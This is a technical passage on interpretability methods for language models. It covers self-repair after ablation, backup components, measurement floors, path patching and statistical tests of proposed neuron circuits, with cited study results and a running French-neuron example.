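In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond to ablation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured two effects for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablation, when later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation may also deprive later layers of information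 they need.

Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. So a layer that directly contributes 1 logit might show an ablation effect of only 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, but this model was trained without it.

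Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit changes by only −0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In practice, the amount varied widely from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

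Part of this effect is an accident of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

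If the original logit is 15 and the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation alone has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide. How often the divisor falls depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell on 91% of tokens when they used activations from other text and on every token when they used zero.

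Individual neurons in later layers account for another part of this compensation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed one head and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final feed-forward layer. On over 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In another model, the neurons responsible differed between prompts, and no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

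"Repair" is a slightly misleading word for this last mechanism, because the head's net contribution was already 0.3 in the intact model, and ablation measured it correctly. The direct effect of 1 overstated that contribution because it left out the later neuron's response to the head.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. They set these to various values and measured how later neurons responded. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

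$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the partner statement. Zero ablation can correspond to very different doses. If a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −1 on the true statement, which is a complete reversal, and a dose of 1 on the false one, which changes nothing.

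Within the normal range of activations, a later neuron's contribution to the verdict was roughly a straight line in the dose:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the neuron opposes the signal from the main neurons. With own = 1 and $\gamma = -3$, it contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup that had switched on, even though the way it responds to the signal hadn't changed. Of the 81 later neurons and other weight directions that Ahmad and colleagues chose, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The chosen components all have weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal probably wouldn't hold more widely.

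*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studies backups that do little until something else fails. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing all three changes the 2.57-logit margin between the names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

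They also prove that no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, since both can give zero. They instead measure each component's effect before and after removing the main set, and rank components by how much the effect grows. In the two-neuron example, removing neuron 2 has an effect of 0 while neuron 1 is present and 1 after neuron 1 is removed, so the growth is 1, compared with 0 for an irrelevant neuron.

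With this score, Gong and colleagues recovered the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score from the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the AUROC fell to 0.40. This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

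Both kinds of response may contribute. According to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the answer, and the rest came from weaker suppression and the final normalisation. But a larger contribution after damage doesn't by itself show that a component was dormant before, so this measurement doesn't settle the disagreement.

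Most of this evidence comes from removing attention heads or whole layers, so it doesn't show how much self-repair to expect after removing 30 French neurons. A researcher can test for it by running the ablation again with all later components fixed at their original outputs. If the loss on French now rises a lot, the neurons do contribute directly, and later components compensated for their removal in the first run. If it still doesn't rise, either the neurons contribute little or they act through the later components that the test holds fixed. A researcher could also use Gong and colleagues' method, removing further groups of neurons with and without the 30 in place and looking for groups that matter only when the 30 are missing.

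### How small an effect can one measure?

For a single neuron, a null result may only mean that the measurement was too coarse. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* found that the median effect of a single neuron was well below the measurement floor of 0.0001, which it estimated by making sham changes about the size of rounding errors. Rankings from the two halves of its data agreed only for much larger groups of neurons.

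| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For groups of more than 100 neurons, the correlation stayed over 0.8. The negative figure for groups of three is presumably noise. The invented French example used 30 neurons. In this model, the ranking of groups that size would still be quite unreliable, though a group with an effect as large as 0.40 would stand out clearly.

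If removing a group of 100 French neurons harms the model's French, the result applies to the group, and the claim that "neuron 1,204 handles French" needs separate evidence. Dividing the group's effect among its members doesn't provide that evidence, because the effect of removing 100 neurons together was typically only about a tenth of the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

These findings come from one family of models and one kind of task, school mathematics. The study's fast method of estimating single-neuron effects also failed its validation check (its rank correlation with real ablation was 0.65), so some of the disagreement between halves may come from the method.

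The floor also applies to an average over all the reasoning text. A neuron that fires on one token in 2,000 and raises the loss by 0.1 there when removed has an average effect of 0.00005, half the floor. Measuring only the tokens where it fires would make the effect easy to see. The median also doesn't describe the most influential neurons, some of which have very large effects. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues replaced a single neuron's activation with its activation on the partner statement, and the gap between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts, summed over both statements of a pair, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. In the three other models, two neurons together had a similarly large effect.

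Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. So a selective neuron can have a large effect, and claims about single neurons can be correct. But swapping activations is a stronger intervention than removal. If the effect were proportional to the change in activation, holding the Llama neuron at its midpoint would lower the gap by only about a quarter.

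A claim about one neuron therefore requires that removing it has a clearly larger effect than a sham change on inputs where the neuron is active, and that this effect replicates on separate data. Without a measurement of that quality, finding that removal did nothing means only that any effect was too small to detect.

### A real effect that barely changes accuracy

Some ablations have measurable effects that don't show up in the headline score. The name-selective features in *From Correlation to Cause* are an example. These are sparse-autoencoder directions, not neurons, and the autoencoder learned them only from prompts in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Removing progressively more of the most selective features gave these results.

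| Features removed | Average margin for the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Accuracy fell slightly after the first removal and not at all after that. The paper concludes that the network has redundant ways to do the task.

The figures are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem, because most removals are irrelevant to any given prompt. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names out of 16, and removing one lowers the margin by about 0.67 on prompts where its name is the answer and hardly at all elsewhere. If all names are equally common, removing ten should lower the average margin by

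$$\frac{10}{16} \times 0.67 \approx 0.42$$

The measured drop was 0.39. A typical prompt therefore lost one relevant feature rather than ten, and the small average effect is about what one would expect from adding up the separate effects. As with the bed unit, averaging over all inputs hides an effect on particular inputs. A prompt that loses its relevant feature still has a margin of around 3, which makes the right name about 20 times as probable as the wrong one, so the rest of the network supplies most of the margin. The fifteen features together account for only 31% of the variance in the activations at that point, which left plenty for later layers to use.

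Among the ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when Sid was the wrong one, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. The paper treats the correlation of −0.56 as a warning against ranking by selectivity, but with only ten features, a correlation of that size has a $p$-value of about 0.09. A ratio also becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero, so it may reflect how little a feature activates on other prompts more than how strongly it responds to its own.

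The effects also depended on the wording. The paper replaced "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a construction like "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The model still chose the right name and the features still fired strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher who had tested that feature only on the second wording would probably have reported no effect.

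## What more it takes to call neurons a circuit

Suppose the 30 French neurons pass every test so far. Removing them damages French far more than removing random or frequency-matched neurons does, and it hardly affects Spanish or Italian. The researcher still has only a list of neurons that matter for French. The neurons might work in stages, or they might all sit in one layer and each raise the scores of French continuations independently. Ablating the whole group could give the same result either way, because it doesn't test the connections between the neurons, the order they act in or what they compute.

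### Why a specific deficit doesn't reveal a function

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion experiments on a system that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which has 3,510 transistors. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and for some of them it stopped only one.

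A transistor whose removal stops Donkey Kong but not two other games has passed an off-target test, yet it isn't specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that aren't particular to any game. Donkey Kong may fail because it needs a certain operation to start and the other two games don't. A fourth game that needs the same operation would also fail.

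The deficit therefore shows which of the tested tasks depend on a part, but not what the part does. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could make the processor repeat a single operation. For French neurons, that would mean testing narrower abilities, such as gender agreement or adjective placement, instead of French as a whole. Unlike transistors, which nobody designs for one game, some neurons could come to serve only French through training. But an ablation that harms only French can't distinguish these neurons from ones with a more general function that the other tested languages happen not to need.

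### Testing the connections

To show that one neuron acts through another, a researcher has to intervene on the connection between them. Suppose neuron $u$ is in an earlier layer than neuron $v$. The researcher replaces the activation of $u$ with $a$, but only in the input to $v$. Leaving aside the normalisation before each layer, the input to $v$ at the same token falls by

$$(n_u - a)\,(w_{\text{out},u} \cdot w_{\text{in},v})$$

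If $u$ has an activation of 1.8, the replacement is 0.2 and the product of the two weight vectors is 0.5, the input to $v$ falls by $(1.8 - 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The rest of the network still receives the original activation of $u$, along with any changes that $v$ passes on. If the loss on French rises, this connection matters. If ablating $u$ everywhere raises the loss but cutting this connection doesn't, $u$ acts mainly through other routes.

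Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a method of this kind, called path patching, and used it on attention heads. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John from the previous section. They worked backwards from the output:

1. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The three copying heads from the previous section, which attend mainly to the right name, gave it most of its advantage.
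2. They then patched the connections into those three heads. Four earlier heads turned out to direct the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name.
3. They patched the connections into those four heads and found others that detect the repetition.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Together they find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Unlike a list of heads, a proposed procedure can be used to predict the model's output on new inputs. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone doesn't explain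 the errors.

This account is still incomplete, particularly for neurons. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers intact and didn't try to explain them, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

Some evaluations of circuits don't test the proposed connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) evaluated circuits for a copying task with two methods. One kept only the circuit's connections. The other, which they describe as more common, kept every connection leaving the components where the circuit's connections start, and gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A set of components can therefore seem sufficient for a task even though the proposed connections between them are not.

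### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average margin for the right name, and $F(C)$ the margin when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without a set of components $K$.

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the model. This is a test of sufficiency.
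- **Completeness** requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ taken from the circuit. Losing the same components should leave the circuit and the model with similar performance.
- **Minimality** requires that for each component $v$ there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every component should matter, at least when certain others are missing.

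The two redundant neurons from the previous section show why all three are needed. Either neuron is enough to give an output of 1 on French text. Suppose there is also a third neuron that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Neuron 1 alone gives the right output, so that circuit is faithful. But if $K$ is neuron 1, removing it drops the circuit's output to 0, while the model's stays at 1 because of neuron 2. In the second row, each neuron passes the minimality test because it matters once the other is gone. Minimality therefore allows backups, which would fail a test that removed only one neuron at a time.

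The 26-head circuit had a margin within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which Wang and colleagues describe as 87% of the model's performance. Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit and the model differed little when $K$ was a random subset or a whole group of heads. But a search that built up $K$ step by step to maximize the difference reached 3.09, nearly the whole original margin, so the circuit fails the strictest version of the test. In the minimality test, every component changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of $K$, though 1% is a fairly low threshold.

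Choosing the most faithful circuit would have meant choosing the worse explanation. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model's margin, but it was clearly less complete. Removing the same heads from both the simpler circuit and the model reduced the circuit's performance much more than the model's.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

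These criteria don't specify how small a difference has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into statistical tests, with circuits made up of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. With the tolerance that they used, the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
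- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the original model's score. If the two are still related, the rest of the network has kept some information about the task.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should change the score more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out what irrelevant connections do, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove connections from those.

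They tested two artificial circuits, which came from programs compiled directly into a transformer's weights, and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
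| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a real circuit can pass the tests. The two circuits that failed every test are from GPT-2 small, while the other two trained circuits are from much smaller models. Removing about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, or about 50% of those in the year circuit, has little effect on faithfulness.

Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each test treats the circuit as ideal unless the data show otherwise. A test with too little data will therefore tend to pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

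They also ran two easier tests that compare the circuit with random ones, much like the random controls for neurons. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's connections. Removing any of the four trained circuits did significantly more damage than removing random connections from outside it. These circuits are therefore not arbitrary, even though they aren't complete or minimal.

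Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't judge a circuit only by the damage from removing it. When the replacement activations came from a matched input, removing the name or year circuit did more damage than removing all of the model's connections. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons instead of sampling. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12, which have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets each. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, inspired the work. In it, removing a group of 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers didn't.

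If $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the right answer's margin after an intervention on the subset $S$, the full set of measurements shows several things about a group:

- **Additivity** is how well the sum of the single-neuron effects predicts the effect of each subset.
- **Pairwise interaction** is the joint effect of two neurons minus their separate effects, $\Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$. For the pair of redundant French neurons, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If two neurons have effects of 0.5 and 0.7 alone and 1.0 together, it is −0.2.
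- **Minimal sets** are subsets that produce the effect although no smaller subset within them does. Two minimal sets that share no neurons are alternatives to each other.
- **Transfer** is whether the same neurons have the same effect on other prompts.

In the first experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted appreciably. Zeroing the same neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These neurons look like a group that handles capitals.

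But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a size of about 2.5 and a typical difference from their average of 0.12. Zero ablation had removed an almost constant signal, as it did for the neuron in the section on ablation methods whose activation was always 5. The model needs the signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital. The comparison with random neurons and the tests of additivity and transfer couldn't have revealed this. Yavuz recommends adding a control that takes replacement activations from other questions of the same kind.

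The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from asking only the first step, who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". The table gives the results for all the questions each model could answer.

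| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the answer changed | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Same, with random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed, across questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two separate sets that each change the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Typical effect on the same question, relative to the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
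| Typical effect on a different question | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The full group of 12 was rarely necessary, and often it wasn't unique. In 17 of the 28 cases where the group changed the answer, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split means little.

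Some link with the margin is expected, however, because each of the two sets has to lower the margin by more than its full value. If effects simply added up and no neurons worked in the opposite direction, the whole group would have to lower the margin by more than twice that value, which is easier when the margin is small. The whole group's typical effect was less than twice the margin even in Llama and Gemma, where most questions had alternatives, so the neurons probably also overlap in what they do. In all three models, subsets had on average about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up the single-neuron effects. Few pairs showed a clear interaction, but many small overlaps could produce this shortfall even if each was too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

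The neurons were mostly specific to their own question, but only part of the effect was specific to the intermediate answer. Activations from a different two-step question also lowered the margin by about 85% to 92%, because they disrupted "Scar" even though they didn't supply "Simba".

Yavuz tested small models on at most 11 questions each, with only one random group per question. The search for alternatives covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so when it found none, others could still exist elsewhere in the model.

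### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should also recur across examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, logic, science questions and choosing between names. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it scored every part of the model by attribution and took the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of parts that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples. The study did this once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and once with single neurons.

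To measure consistency, it calculated how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, for each task it ablated the task's own circuit and the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy. The table shows the results for two attribution methods, one based on integrated gradients and one on relevance propagation.

| | Components | Neurons |
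|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra damage from the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

The components recurred, but removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task nearly as much as removing that task's own circuit. Huang similarly found that the copying heads mattered, but not specifically for copying. The neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of them recurred. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, too, the most stable rankings were among the worst.

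One reason for the low figure may be that the top 10% of neurons is over 20,000 neurons per example, many of which probably have tiny effects and noisy scores. But neurons were much less consistent than components at every cut-off from 1% to 30%. The neurons that did recur mattered, since removing them generally did more damage than removing random ones. The exception was the task of choosing between names, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. All five models started at 100% on that task, so the removal could have weakened their preference for the correct name without lowering accuracy.

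The specificity results don't depend much on the replacement value. When the experiments were repeated with mean ablation, the accuracy drops correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 for components, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. The neurons' specificity gaps under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.93 and 0.85. The choice of attribution method mattered far more. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

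The study calls these sets circuits, but it selected only their parts and included whatever connections the model has between them. Under the definition used here, its neuron circuits are well-tested lists of neurons rather than circuits.

### Different circuits for the same computation

If two methods or data sets give different circuits, the model does not necessarily have two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by varying only how common the words were in a copying task. The model saw five words followed by a target, then ten other words, then the first five again, and had to produce the target. In each of five models, they extracted circuits for four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition, with three runs for each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

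The circuits differed in structure between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare words in a special way. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the connections that seemed specific to one band helped about as much on the rest. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when they swapped internal activations between bands. Repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits too, so much of the variation comes from the extraction method.

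They call this phantom specialisation. Finding no difference is convincing only if the method could have found one, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the procedure from the main experiment detected the difference. That experiment could still have missed very small advantages, of around one to three percentage points, and differences between features within a single component.

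*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a more extreme case in the task of choosing between names. Two subgraphs both reached perfect accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their combined contents. Finding a circuit that works doesn't show that it is the only one, so "a circuit for" is usually a safer description than "the circuit for".

### Groups of neurons that pass stronger tests

Small groups of neurons may still have identifiable roles. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what they should do. For each of ten million prompts, it used activation times gradient to find the five most influential neurons in each layer. It then looked for "communities", groups of neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

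It tested the communities on ten million other prompts, using KL divergence to measure how far an ablation changed the model's predictions (0 means no change). A community had to meet three conditions in the same set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Keeping the community and removing the other feed-forward neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2. A few neurons stay in place because they are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.
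- Removing the community along with those other neurons changes the prediction by at least 0.7. Without this condition, any group would seem sufficient in layers that don't matter to the prompt.

One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Keeping only the six and four of the widely influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. This is strong evidence that the community has a specific role, and it is stronger because the prompts were sampled by their last word instead of by whether the community passed the test.

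The study also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons. With the other neurons in those layers removed, keeping only one of the six, in layer 14, gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing. But removing that neuron from the full group had little effect, because the other five compensated for it. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

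On 10.3% of prompts, at least one community passed all three tests, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The baseline matters because many combinations of communities and layers could pass on each prompt. Passing in a single layer was enough to count, and only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed in twelve or more layers. "Sufficient" here means sufficient within those layers, with attention and all the other layers still working.

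The study describes its communities as candidates for further analysis. Some may be circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps, while others may just add the same signal to the residual stream several times. The study didn't test the connections between neurons, and it measured and intervened only at the last token.

According to the community study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement that were as small and faithful as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features. It also identified neurons for the intermediate steps in answering questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Yavuz notes that steering these neurons changes the model's output. Changing an intermediate step is more informative than removing it, because the proposed computation predicts which new answer should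 appear.

The community study also describes work by Feucht and colleagues on 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. Feucht and colleagues first used interventions to find the directions that carry the relevant values, then selected neurons whose outgoing weights align with those directions. The same mechanism handles ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. A researcher who ablated these neurons and tested only calendar questions could have called them calendar neurons, a mistake similar to the one about the Donkey Kong transistors.

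### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives a scale of claims about the French neurons. Every claim after the first needs both a measured effect from ablation and the evidence in its row.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| The neurons respond more to French than to other text, including on held-out data | "selective for French" |
| Ablating them changes the output on held-out French text more than ablating random neurons from the same layers | "has an effect on the model's French" |
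| The effect is also larger than for neurons matched on frequency and displacement, and much larger than on off-target tasks where the candidates are active | "has a specific effect on French" |
| Replacing their activations with values from other French sentences changes the output in the way that the difference in content predicts | "carries information about" that content |
| The behaviour survives when only these neurons remain in the tested layers | "sufficient for" the behaviour "within these layers" |
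| Interventions support the connections, and the proposed computation correctly predicts results on new inputs | "part of a circuit for" a named computation |

The claim should also name the group of neurons and the ability that the researcher tested. If the test used only gender agreement, the neurons should be described as "part of a circuit for gender agreement in French" rather than "part of the French circuit".

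By this scale, the 12 neurons from the capital-city experiment affect the answers, but there is no evidence that they carry information about capitals. The six "an" neurons have a specific effect and are sufficient within their six layers for most of the prompts tested. Calling them a circuit would require evidence of how they affect one another, or evidence that each adds to the same output independently.
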